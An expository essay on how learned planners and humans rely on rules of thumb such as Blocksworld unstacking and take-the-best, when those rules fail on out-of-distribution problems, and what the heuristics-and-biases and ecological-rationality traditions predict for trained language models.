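# Heuristic shortcuts in learned planners and when they fail out of distribution

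## What planning is, and what it means to solve it by rule of thumb

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. For example, a planner might decide which packages a truck should load and where it should drive, or in what order a robot should move a set of objects. For most of the field's history, people wrote planning programs by hand, and nearly all of these programs worked by search. Trained neural networks can now plan too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) found that the best language model they tested slightly outperformed the leading hand-written planners on competition-style problems.

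Such a network may arrive at its plans by working through possible futures systematically, or by applying rules of thumb that happened to work on its training problems. On familiar problems the two methods can produce identical plans, and the difference appears only when the problems change.

### States, actions, goals and plans

A *state* is a complete description of a situation at one moment. An *action* changes one state into another and can be taken only when certain conditions hold. A *goal* is a condition that some states satisfy. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that ends in a state satisfying the goal. A *planner* is any system that takes a start state, a goal and the available actions, and outputs actions meant to reach the goal, though the output may be wrong. A *learned planner* is one whose behaviour comes from training a neural network.

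The field's standard example is Blocksworld. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) gives the usual rules. A set of cubical blocks sits on a table large enough to hold all of them side by side. Each block rests on the table or on exactly one other block, and has at most one block directly on top of it. The only action is to move a block with nothing on top of it to the table or onto another uncovered block. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of blocks. By the counting formula used in *Blocks World Revisited* (Slaney and Thiébaux, 2001), four blocks have 73 arrangements and ten have almost 59 million.

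Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the types of objects, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. A task file lists the particular objects, the start state and the goal. PDDL versions of Blocksworld often treat lifting a block and setting it down as separate actions, but the counts below treat the two together as one move.

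A plan is *valid* if it works, and *optimal* if no other valid plan is shorter (or has a lower total weight, where actions are weighted differently). In Blocksworld, valid plans are easy to find but optimal ones can be very hard to find, so a planner's success rate means little without knowing which kind the test required.

### Search, and the place of a heuristic in it

The simplest way to find a plan is to try everything in order. Breadth-first search lists every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on until it reaches a goal state. This is a *complete search*, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. But the memory it needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution, as Nau notes in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*.

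A *heuristic function* reduces the computation a search needs by estimating how far each state is from the goal, so that the search can examine promising states first. The standard example is route-finding, with straight-line distance as the estimate of the remaining road distance. Torralba and Croitoru (2018), in their lecture *Heuristic Search*, point out the trade-off: an estimate of zero for every state takes no computation but is useless, while a perfect estimate requires solving the whole problem.

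Greedy best-first search and A* (pronounced "A star") use the estimate, usually written *h*, in slightly different ways. Both keep a list of states they have reached but not yet explored. Greedy best-first search always picks the state with the smallest *h*. A* picks the one with the smallest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the lowest cost found so far for getting from the start to that state. Greedy best-first search is complete if it checks that it never explores the same state twice, though its plans may be far from optimal. A* is complete and, if *h* never overestimates, optimal.

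Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved the optimality result in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). Suppose A* were about to return a route that was not the cheapest. Some state on the cheapest route would still be on the list with its true *g*. Because *h* does not overestimate, that state's *g* + *h* could not exceed the cheapest cost, so A* would have taken it first.

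Torralba and Croitoru illustrate a badly wrong estimate with a journey from central Africa to Patagonia without a boat that can cross an ocean. Straight-line distance leads the search towards the African coast, but the real route runs through Asia and North America. Greedy best-first search wastes a lot of time near the coast, but it eventually tries the other routes because they are still on its list. Hill-climbing, which moves to whichever neighbouring state has the smallest *h* and doesn't keep a list of alternatives, can stay stuck at the coast forever.

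A planner can also skip search entirely and use a rule that maps the current state and goal directly to the next action. This is very fast, but a bad rule leads to wrong answers because there is no search to correct its errors, whereas a bad estimate makes a complete search slower.

A language model could search in two places, the forward pass and the chain of thought. A *forward pass* is a single run of the network from its input to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the problem is. The *chain of thought* is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input to the next forward pass, so the text can serve as what *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) calls a working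 memory. It can hold a list of states, a record of failed attempts, or a change of course. It can also hold the step-by-step execution of a simple rule, so a long chain of thought doesn't prove that the model searched.

### Two rules for Blocksworld

Suppose a tower has A on B, B on C, C on D, and D on the table. If the only goal is for A to be on the table, one move is enough.

A crude rule solves this problem and every other solvable Blocksworld problem: put everything on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up. To count its moves one has to settle where B, C and D should end up, since the goal does not mention them. Gupta and Nau show how to complete such a goal without making the shortest plan any longer, and here their method leaves B on C on D as it was. The crude rule then moves A, B and C down to the table, puts C back on D, and puts B back on C. That is five moves where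 one suffices. (If nobody minds where the other blocks end up, the rule has nothing to rebuild and stops after three.)

Four of the five moves come after the problem is already solved, because the rule is to take the whole tower apart without checking the goal. Checking the goal after every move would fix this case, but not the rule. Suppose there is also a second tower, E on F, and the goal is to put A on E and leave everything else in place. One move is still enough, but the rule takes eight, and checking the goal after each move would not end it early. The number of wasted moves also has no upper limit. For a single tower of 100 blocks with only the top one out of place, the rule takes 197 moves when one would do. Strong planners use this rule nonetheless, and Corrêa and colleagues often saw it in the written reasoning of Google's Gemini models.

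A small refinement to the rule removes most of the wasted moves. A block is *misplaced* if it, or any block underneath it, is not where the completed goal requires. The refined rule, which Slaney and Thiébaux call "unstack-stack", puts only the misplaced blocks on the table and then builds the goal. In the four-block example, it moves only A.

The refined rule always succeeds if the goal is possible. The top block of a tower can always go to the table, because the table has room for every block. Once all the misplaced blocks are on the table, the planner can build each goal tower from the bottom up.

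The refined rule also never uses more than twice the optimal number of moves. If *k* blocks are misplaced, any plan must move each of them at least once, so the optimal plan has at least *k* moves. The refined rule moves each misplaced block at most twice, once to the table and once to its final place, and moves no other blocks, so its plan has at most 2*k* moves. Gupta and Nau proved this bound for a slightly better version of the rule, which moves a block straight to its final place whenever that place is ready.

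The hard part is closing the remaining gap. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is A on D and B on C. A and B each sit on the other's destination, so one of them has to move to the table first, and the shortest plan has three moves instead of two. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. When a problem has no deadlocks, their version of the rule finds an optimal plan without search. When several deadlocks overlap, a planner must choose which blocks to move to the table, and the obvious choice can be wrong. In one of their examples, moving block *j* to the table breaks three deadlocks at once, while each alternative breaks only two. But every plan that moves *j* to the table takes at least 16 moves, and a plan that avoids this move takes only 15.

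Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems where nobody has found one. In practice, near-optimal rules work for far more blocks than optimal planning does. The page *Blocks World*, by Slaney and Thiébaux, lists a 1995 report on near-optimal rules with the subtitle "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second", while their program for optimal plans handles about 150 blocks.

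### The same habit in Sokoban

The refined rule is reliable because any move in Blocksworld can be reversed and the table never fills up, so a poor move only delays the planner a little.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares, but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. *PACE* (2026) contrasts this with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can undo any mistake. The rule "push each box towards the nearest marked square" would solve plenty of easy Sokoban levels, but on others a single push would make the level unsolvable.

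Adding a ban on pushing boxes into unmarked corners would improve the rule somewhat, but it would not catch every dead end. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) runs a solver after every push and sorts dead ends by cause, from boxes in corners to positions that only a full search can prove unsolvable. Sokoban is also much harder in general than Blocksworld. As *SokoBench* (2026) notes, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so finding any solution, not just the shortest, is hard in the worst case.

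Dead ends also limit search methods that discard alternatives. Torralba and Croitoru describe a variant of hill-climbing that searches outwards from its current state until it finds a better one, then commits to it. This method is complete if its estimate reaches zero only at the goal and the problem has no reachable dead ends that the estimate fails to recognise. Blocksworld meets the condition on dead ends, but Sokoban generally does not. A rule's perfect record in one domain therefore reflects the domain as much as the rule, and gives little reason to trust the rule in other domains.

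### Shortcuts, and four ways a problem can change

From here on, a *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training problems by using a regularity in them, without the computation the task requires in general. A model that unstacks every tower is using a shortcut, but it isn't cheating, and its plans are valid. The term doesn't cover models that find the answer key or tamper with the program that checks their plans.

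Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the task. The refined rule is a correct algorithm for finding a valid Blocksworld plan of any length. If the task is to find the shortest plan, the rule is a shortcut that relies on problems having few deadlocks. If the task is planning in general, it relies on moves being reversible and on there being somewhere to put things.

A problem is *out of distribution* when it comes from a different source than the training problems. The term covers several different situations, and a planner may handle one and fail at another.

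Renaming the symbols is logically the mildest change, because it leaves the problem's structure unchanged. Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings, which is called *obfuscation*. Classical planners perform identically on the renamed problems. A rule that depends on the relations between objects also still works, but one that depends on the word "table" fails.

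Enlarging a problem adds objects without changing the rules of the domain. PlanBench, a common test of language models, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks; Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477. Failure on large problems does not by itself show which procedure a model was using. Both Blocksworld rules of thumb stay correct at any size, but a model following one can still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps, and a genuine search can run out of space.

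Altering the structure removes a regularity that a rule may depend on. Bohnet and colleagues first tested problems with at most one relevant block in each tower, so that a planner could clear each tower separately. They then put two in each tower, so the towers were no longer independent. Gupta and Nau describe a more severe alteration, in which the table has only three places, the blocks vary in size, and a larger block cannot go on a smaller one. Blocksworld can then reproduce the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so no rule that moves each block at most twice can solve it.

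In the last kind of change, an adversary who knows the rule looks for legal problems on which it fails. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests planners on Pac-Man mazes that can be finished only by going for the farther food first. A rule's average success is a poor guide to such cases, because the adversary can pick rare ones. The possible damage depends on the domain. In Blocksworld, an adversary can make the refined rule produce a plan of at most twice the necessary length, but in Pac-Man, one well-chosen maze is enough to make a planner that follows "nearest food first" lose.

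## Two accounts of when simple rules succeed

Psychologists were arguing about rules like "nearest food first" decades before anyone trained a network to plan, and the argument produced two research programmes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began *heuristics and biases* in the early 1970s, studying people's mental rules through the systematic errors the rules cause. Gerd Gigerenzer's group developed *ecological rationality* in the 1990s, arguing that a simple rule is rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment. In both literatures, a "heuristic" is a rule of thumb for reaching a judgement or choice, which is broader than the distance estimate that guides a search program.

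The idea of fit goes back at least to Herbert Simon's 1956 article *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*. In economic theory, a rational agent listed every possible outcome, ranked them all and assigned each a probability. Simon doubted that any real organism could do this. As Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) recount in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, Simon proposed that organisms "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. He also proposed that environments have properties that let organisms get by with simpler ways of choosing.

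Simon modeled an animal looking for food where food is rare. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice* rebuilds this model on a grid to show how much the animal gains from seeing further. Suppose, for illustration, that one spot in 1,000 holds food, at random, and the animal starves unless it finds some within 100 moves. It wanders until it sees food, then goes straight there. If each move brings one new spot into view, the animal finds food in time about 10% of the time. If each move brings 50 new spots into view, it succeeds more than 99% of the time, without using a map or comparing routes. But if all the food were behind one long wall, the same animal would probably starve, even with the same eyesight.

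### Tversky and Kahneman: finding the rule through its errors

People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This usually works, because distant things do look more blurred. But things seem too far away in poor visibility and too near on a very clear day, so an observer who knows the rule and the weather can predict the direction of the error. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used this example to introduce their account of how people judge probabilities.

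They described three such rules. *Representativeness* means judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. In their best-known test of it, participants read personality sketches and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told one group that the sketches came at random from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

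By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is an engineer equal the odds before reading the sketch multiplied by a factor *L*, which measures how strongly the sketch points to an engineer. The first group's odds should have been 7/3 × *L* and the second group's 3/7 × *L*. Dividing the first by the second cancels *L* and leaves 49/9, so the first group's odds should have been about 5.44 times the second's. The experimenters did not need to know how informative a sketch was to make this prediction.

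The two groups gave nearly the same answers when they had a sketch, but without one they used the proportions correctly and answered 0.7 and 0.3. One sketch deliberately contained nothing relevant, describing a man called Dick as 30, married, able and well liked. It still led both groups to ignore the proportions and put the probability at 0.5.

*Availability* means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it had more men or women. They picked whichever sex had the more famous names.

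*Anchoring* means starting from an initial number and adjusting it too little. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The chance of drawing a red marble seven times in a row is only 48% when each draw has a 90% chance of success, yet most participants preferred this bet to a single draw with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that when a project needs many steps to go right, people who anchor on the chance of each step will be too optimistic about the whole project.

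These experiments show that the rules exist and which way they err, but not how often they err in ordinary life, because the experimenters chose problems that would expose errors. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, make this complaint about nearly every experiment in the programme.

### Take-the-best and the German cities

Gigerenzer's group wanted heuristics precise enough to run on a computer. Their main example, *take-the-best*, decides which of two objects scores higher on something unknown, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses *cues*, which are yes-or-no facts like whether a city has a team in the top football league. Gigerenzer and Brighton break it into three parts:

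- **Search rule:** go through the cues in order of validity.
- **Stopping rule:** stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
- **Decision rule:** choose the object for which that cue is positive.

The *validity* of a cue is how often it gives the right answer when it distinguishes between two options. For German cities with more than 100,000 people, the football cue has a validity of 87%, meaning that when only one of two cities has a team, that city is larger 87% of the time. Being the national capital has a validity of 100%, but it distinguishes between the cities in only about 2% of pairs.

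In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) ran a contest on the 83 German cities of that size, using nine cues. They simulated people who had heard of some of the cities and knew some of the facts, and tested each simulated person on all 3,403 pairs. Take-the-best had an extra first step, which was to choose the recognised city if the person recognised only one of the two. In a pilot study with students in Chicago, the recognised city was the larger one in about 80% of such pairs.

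The table gives the average results. Guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | How it decides | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | First cue that separates the cities, in order of validity | 65.8% |
| Weighted tallying | Adds up the positive cues, weighted by validity | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | Fits a weight to each cue, allowing for overlap between cues | 65.7% |
| Tallying | Counts the positive cues | 65.6% |
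| Minimalist | First cue that separates the cities, in random order | 64.7% |
| Take-the-last | Starts with the cue that settled the previous pair | 64.5% |
| Weighted linear model | Like weighted tallying, but negative cues subtract | 62.3% |
| Unit-weight linear model | Adds one for a positive cue, subtracts one for a negative cue | 62.1% |

Take-the-best tied for first place while looking up an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible cue values, whereas the rules that combine cues looked up all 20. Most cities have more negative cues than positive ones, so the two linear models that came last often scored a familiar city below one the person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these models choose the recognised city too, they did as well as take-the-best, so its lead over them did not come from stopping early.

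So the contest showed that ignoring most of the information didn't reduce accuracy here, which was surprising at the time. It's weaker evidence for the particular design of take-the-best. Working out the order of the cues takes a lot of counting, yet a rule that used them in random order was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate.

In the contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein first presented the pairs in a systematic order, starting with the largest city against every other city. This accidentally favoured take-the-last, which beat the other rules by about ten percentage points. When the same large city keeps coming up, a cue that has just favoured it will probably favour it again. With the pairs in random order, the advantage vanished and take-the-last fell behind tallying. Its earlier advantage came from a shortcut that relied on the order of the questions, which has no connection with the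 size of German cities.

### When one cue is enough

Suppose two objects are compared on three cues, each worth 1 if positive and 0 if negative, and the correct choice is the object with the higher weighted sum. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with the sum. An object that is ahead on the first cue leads by 4, and the other two cues can reduce that lead by at most 2 + 1 = 3. If the objects tie on the first cue, the one ahead on the second leads by 2, and the third cue can reduce that lead by at most 1.

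The same argument works for any number of yes-or-no cues, as long as each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights. Researchers call such weights *non-compensatory* because no combination of later cues can outweigh an earlier one.

If the weights change to 4, 3 and 2, the order of the cues stays the same, so take-the-best makes the same choices as before. But between an object with the cues (1,0,0) and one with (0,1,1), take-the-best chooses the first, even though the second has the higher weighted sum, 5 to 4.

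Three yes-or-no cues allow eight profiles, which make 28 pairs, and take-the-best still agrees with the sum on all but this one. If all 28 pairs are equally common, the change in weights lowers accuracy by less than 4%, but if the environment presents only that pair, the rule is always wrong.

Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, checked how often real data meet these conditions by training linear rules on 51 datasets, on subjects from ecology to sport, and examining the rules' weights. In versions of the data with only yes-or-no cues, the weights were non-compensatory 17% of the time on average, and almost never in 32 of the datasets. Yet in the median dataset, the first cue that separated two objects agreed with the full weighted sum for 96% of pairs with yes-or-no cues and 85% with the original numerical cues.

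Part of the explanation is *dominance*. If one object is at least as good as another on every cue and better on some, any sensible rule will choose it. A looser version is much more common. For example, one pile of US coins might have 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, while another has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile doesn't dominate the second, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But if you count the coins from the most valuable kind down, the first pile is ahead at every stage, by 6 to 3, then 10 to 8, then 12 to 9. You can therefore tell that it is worth more if you know only the order of the coins' values. In the yes-or-no datasets, an average of 87% of pairs could be decided this way or were exact ties.

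High agreement can therefore come from the pairs that happen to turn up, even when the weights are unfavourable. Such success may not carry over to a new source of problems, because the pairs can change even if the weights stay the same. Success also varied a lot between datasets. In the worst numerical one, the one-cue rule was about half as accurate as the linear rule.

### Why ignoring information can help

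In the account above, a simple rule could at best match the weighted sum. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate, even when information and thinking time are unlimited.

The argument is statistical. Imagine training the same method on many different samples from one source. Its predictions for a given case will vary from sample to sample. *Bias* is the gap between their average and the truth, and *variance* is how widely they scatter around that average. The error of any one prediction is its distance from the average prediction plus the average prediction's distance from the truth. Square this sum and average it over all the samples, and the cross term cancels, because the distances from the average prediction sum to zero. What remains is

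expected squared error = bias² + variance,

plus whatever random noise in the outcome no method could predict.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose someone wants to estimate how much warmer one town is than another. The true average difference is 2 degrees, and the daily difference has a variance of 36. A lazy rule is to assume there is no difference. It has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. Averaging the readings from *n* independent days has no bias and a variance of 36/*n*, so its error is 9 with four days of readings, 4 with nine and 1 with 36. The lazy rule is therefore better when there are fewer than nine days of readings.

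The lazy rule works well only because the towns are similar. If they were 8 degrees apart, its error would rise to 64, while the error of averaging four days' readings would still be 9.

Multiple regression estimates many weights at once, so it can suffer from high variance. *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* gives the example of predicting how many pupils will drop out of a school. Adding the school's colours may seem to improve the model on the existing data, but only because the model is fitting noise. Tallying estimates no weights, and take-the-best needs only their order.

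Gigerenzer and Brighton report results from 20 studies that tested regression, tallying and take-the-best on new data, with questions such as which of two Chicago schools would have the higher drop-out rate. Regression fitted the known data best but predicted the new data worst. Take-the-best predicted most accurately while using 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for the other two. Earlier work had found that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues overlap, and there are at most ten objects per cue.

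However, plain regression is a weak baseline. Statisticians often reduce its variance by penalising large weights, which adds some bias. Şimşek did this, and it improved the linear rule in most of the datasets, by as much as 19% in one. The one-cue rule's median accuracy was 96% of the penalised linear rule's with numerical cues, and nearly equal to it with yes-or-no cues. It remained competitive but no longer had a general advantage. Reducing variance still helps when data are scarce, but using a simple rule is only one way to do it.

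The argument also applies only partly to planning. A Blocksworld planner is given the full start state and goal, so it has nothing to estimate from a sample. The difficulty is computing the shortest plan. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) distinguishes *uncertainty*, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes, from *intractability*, where the best answer exists but nobody can compute it. Simple rules may help with both, for different reasons. Variance matters again if the planner had to learn its rule from a limited set of examples.

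Another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, is that simple rules would fail in competitive settings, because catching a liar is a different problem from catching a ball. Hertwig and colleagues reply that opponents are hard to predict, and that unpredictability tends to favour simple rules. They add that game theory's equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be best only when the opponent plays it too. This answer is reasonable for a one-off encounter with a stranger, but it doesn't help against an opponent who knows the rule and can choose the (1,0,0) against (0,1,1) case every time.

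### The exchange of 1996

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in the heuristics-and-biases literature did not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and ignored important evidence. Gigerenzer answered the same year. *The rationality wars* openly describes the quarrel from Gigerenzer's side.

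Much of it concerned the wording of questions. In a famous problem, participants read a description of Linda that suggests she is a feminist. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right if "likely" refers to mathematical probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer pointed out that the error largely disappears when the question is about frequencies: of 100 people like Linda, how many are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers?

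Kahneman and Tversky replied that judgements of frequency show large and systematic biases too. Their 1974 article already contained examples. In one, people estimated how many different committees they could form from a group of ten. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because choosing two people to include is the same as choosing eight to leave out. The median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Gigerenzer later reported failing to replicate another of the frequency results, about the positions of letters in words. The evidence suggests that asking about frequencies removes some errors and leaves others.

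Gigerenzer also objected that "representativeness" and "availability" were labels that could explain almost any result after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure representativeness directly, without defining it in advance. Their earlier work had done something like this, finding that people rank a person's possible occupations in the same order whether they are judging how probable each one is or how similar the person is to its stereotype.

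That answers part of the objection. Some of the labels do make definite predictions. Anchoring, for example, implies that people will overestimate the chance that every step of a plan succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one part of a complex machine fails. But the theory doesn't predict which heuristic people will use on a new question. In the engineer experiment, people could have anchored on the stated figure of 70%, and their answers about Dick would then have stayed near 0.7. Take-the-best has less of this problem, because anyone can work out in advance which pairs it will get wrong.

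The deepest disagreement was about what counts as an error. Gigerenzer argued that many statisticians don't assign probabilities to single events, such as Linda's having a certain job, so psychologists shouldn't call people irrational for breaking the rules of probability when judging such events. Kahneman and Tversky called this "normative agnosticism" and defended their standards. Gigerenzer also objected that the experimenters in the engineer study had made up the sketches but told participants they were drawn at random. When he and his colleagues let participants draw from a real urn, the participants mostly took the proportions into account.

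The urn result is a good reason not to treat neglect of proportions as a fixed feature of the mind. Other findings show errors whichever standard is used. For example, a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the gap between 25 and 45 is an error.

### How much the two sides disagree

The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in 2002 that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Without the rhetoric, one side holds that people reason badly on many problems, and the other holds that they reason well on many problems, often different ones, so both can be right. Gigerenzer rejects this description of the debate because it treats the question as how rational people are, when the two sides disagree about what should count as rational.

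Both positions have some merit. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, supports reconciling them by pointing to a difference in method. Errors tend to be larger when experimenters describe a problem once in words, and smaller when people can practise and learn from feedback. The two programmes should also agree on what will happen when the rule and environment are fully specified. For example, both should accept that take-the-best fails on (1,0,0) against (0,1,1) when the weights are 4, 3 and 2.

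But they can still disagree about whether a rule is rational. The Minimalist rule, which uses cues in random order, can choose city A over B, B over C, and C over A. That is a clear failure if the rule is judged by consistency, but it was only about one percentage point less accurate than the best rule in the contest. Gigerenzer adds that a search of more than 100 studies reporting such inconsistent preferences found no evidence that they had cost anyone money.

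Planning avoids much of this dispute, because a plan either reaches the goal or doesn't. The two traditions have also come closer together on the practical question of when to trust a rule. In 2009 Kahneman wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. They had expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A fire commander may meet both conditions, but someone who picks shares probably fails the first, even after a long career.

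They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Tversky and Kahneman had given one reason in 1974. People become more confident when their pieces of information agree, even if the pieces agree only because they repeat each other.

Bhui and colleagues describe a similar distinction between *kind* environments, where feedback is prompt and complete, and *wicked* ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. For example, an early bad experience can put someone off an option for good, so they never find out that it is usually fine.

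Even in a kind environment, feedback justifies trusting a rule only on problems like those seen in training. If the pair (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) never comes up there, years of perfect feedback will not reveal the flaw in take-the-best.

### Counting the cost of thinking

*Resource rationality*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 article, is a third position. On this view, the rational way of thinking is the one, among those the agent can carry out, that gives the best average results when weighed against the time and computation it uses.

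On this view, some biases may be worth having. Suppose an estimate starts at an anchor 40 units from the truth, and each round of adjustment halves the remaining error but takes effort equivalent to 3 units of error. Error and effort together total 40 with no adjustment, 23 after one round, 16 after two, 14 after three and 14.5 after four. It is therefore best to stop after three rounds, with the estimate still 5 units from the truth on the anchor's side. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would record this as insufficient adjustment.

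This approach keeps the ideal answer as a standard, as Tversky and Kahneman did, and shares Gigerenzer's view that using a simple rule can be the right thing to do. Bhui and colleagues note that take-the-best can approximate Bayesian reasoning for someone who starts out nearly certain that one cue matters most, and that tallying can do so for someone who starts out nearly certain that all the cues matter about equally.

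The approach has two well-known problems. First, working out how much to think also takes thinking, and so does working out how much to think about that. Something has to stop the regress, perhaps habits from evolution or earlier learning. Second, a researcher who can freely choose the penalty for thinking can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the example above, if each round of adjustment carried a penalty of 50 units, it would be best not to adjust at all. The theory makes real predictions only when researchers measure the penalty independently.

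All of these positions make a rule's success depend on its environment, but philosophers disagree about whether its rationality does too. Suppose two people with the same experience both use take-the-best for the same reasons. One lives where the weights are 4, 2 and 1, the other where they are 4, 3 and 2, and neither has met a pair that would reveal the difference. According to an *externalist* view, the first person may be rational and the second not, because of a fact that neither knows. In *Ecological rationality without externalism*, Thorstad (2026) notes that most theories of ecological rationality have been externalist. Thorstad develops a non-externalist alternative that still ties rationality to the environment, and applies it to people caught in poverty traps. The dispute affects how to judge the second person's reasoning but not the outcome when (0,1,1) comes up.

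## What the two accounts predict for a trained model

A trained network's closest equivalent to an environment is its training data. Training strengthens any rule that gets the training problems right, even if the rule works only because of how those problems happened to be chosen. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes this view of language models and argues that we can predict where a model will fail if we know its training task, training data and architecture. Neither Gigerenzer's group nor Tversky and Kahneman developed their theories with neural networks in mind, so the predictions about planners below are inferences from their work.

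### Broken regularities and misleading resemblances

A planner trained only on Blocksworld problems without deadlocks could get a perfect record with the rule "find a misplaced block that can go straight to its final place and move it there", because these problems always have such a block until they are solved. The rule would also solve a new deadlock-free problem with 1,000 blocks in the fewest possible moves. But it would get stuck on the four-block problem with a deadlock, because neither A nor B can go straight to its final place.

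Ecological rationality predicts that a learned planner will fail when a regularity its rule relies on no longer holds, even on easy problems. The rule should keep working on very large problems if the regularity still holds, apart from errors in applying it.

The heuristics-and-biases programme suggests testing a planner on problems that resemble a familiar one but have a different answer. A planner that went by resemblance would output the plan for the familiar problem, so this account predicts both when errors will occur and what they will be. Later psychologists developed *dual-process* theories, which attribute such errors to fast, intuitive thinking that slower, deliberate thinking can sometimes override. By analogy, a planner should make fewer of these errors when it writes a chain of thought first.

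The two predictions coincide when a small edit to a familiar problem breaks the regularity the usual solution depends on. They differ when a problem breaks the regularity but resembles nothing the planner has seen. Ecological rationality still predicts failure, while heuristics and biases, which relies on resemblance, predicts no particular wrong answer. Heuristics and biases also gives no special reason to expect success with 1,000 blocks.

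The two accounts also imply different attacks. An adversary guided by ecological rationality would study the training data, find a regularity that the problems share, and build a legal problem that lacks it. One guided by resemblance wouldn't need the training data, because a small edit to a famous problem might be enough.

The biggest practical difference is how to repair the planner. On the ecological account, the remedy is to change the training environment, here by adding problems with deadlocks. Deliberation wouldn't help if the planner only applied the same rule more carefully. However, the new training problems will have regularities of their own, so the adversary may just have to look for another one to exploit.

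On the heuristics-and-biases account, the remedy is to add deliberation and checks. A program that tests whether each plan reaches the goal would catch the failure on the four-block problem, but it would accept a valid plan that was longer than necessary.

### Can anyone define the environment in advance?

One objection to the ecological prediction is that no result could count against the account if its defenders may define "environment" after seeing the result. They could explain any planner's failure by finding some difference from the training problems and saying that the environment changed, and any success by saying that the important regularities were still there. Gigerenzer made much the same complaint about "representativeness".

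This is a serious difficulty when the subject is a person, because nobody has a record of everything a person has encountered. But a network's training data are files, which a researcher who has them can search before running any test. The researcher can name a regularity in the data, list problems that follow it and problems that break it, and predict which ones the planner will solve. If the planner solves both kinds equally well, the prediction was wrong.

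Naming the regularity in advance matters as much as having the data, because any large dataset contains countless regularities, and choosing among them afterwards would raise the same objection again.

The reply also works less well for large language models than for small networks trained on a known set of problems. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data of large models as "vast and opaque". Researchers without access to the data have to use a stand-in, such as how often something appears on the internet.

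### Errors predicted from internet text

McCoy and colleagues used such a stand-in. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so the researchers predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

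One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

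The result was similar for arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It correctly reversed 97% of word lists when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

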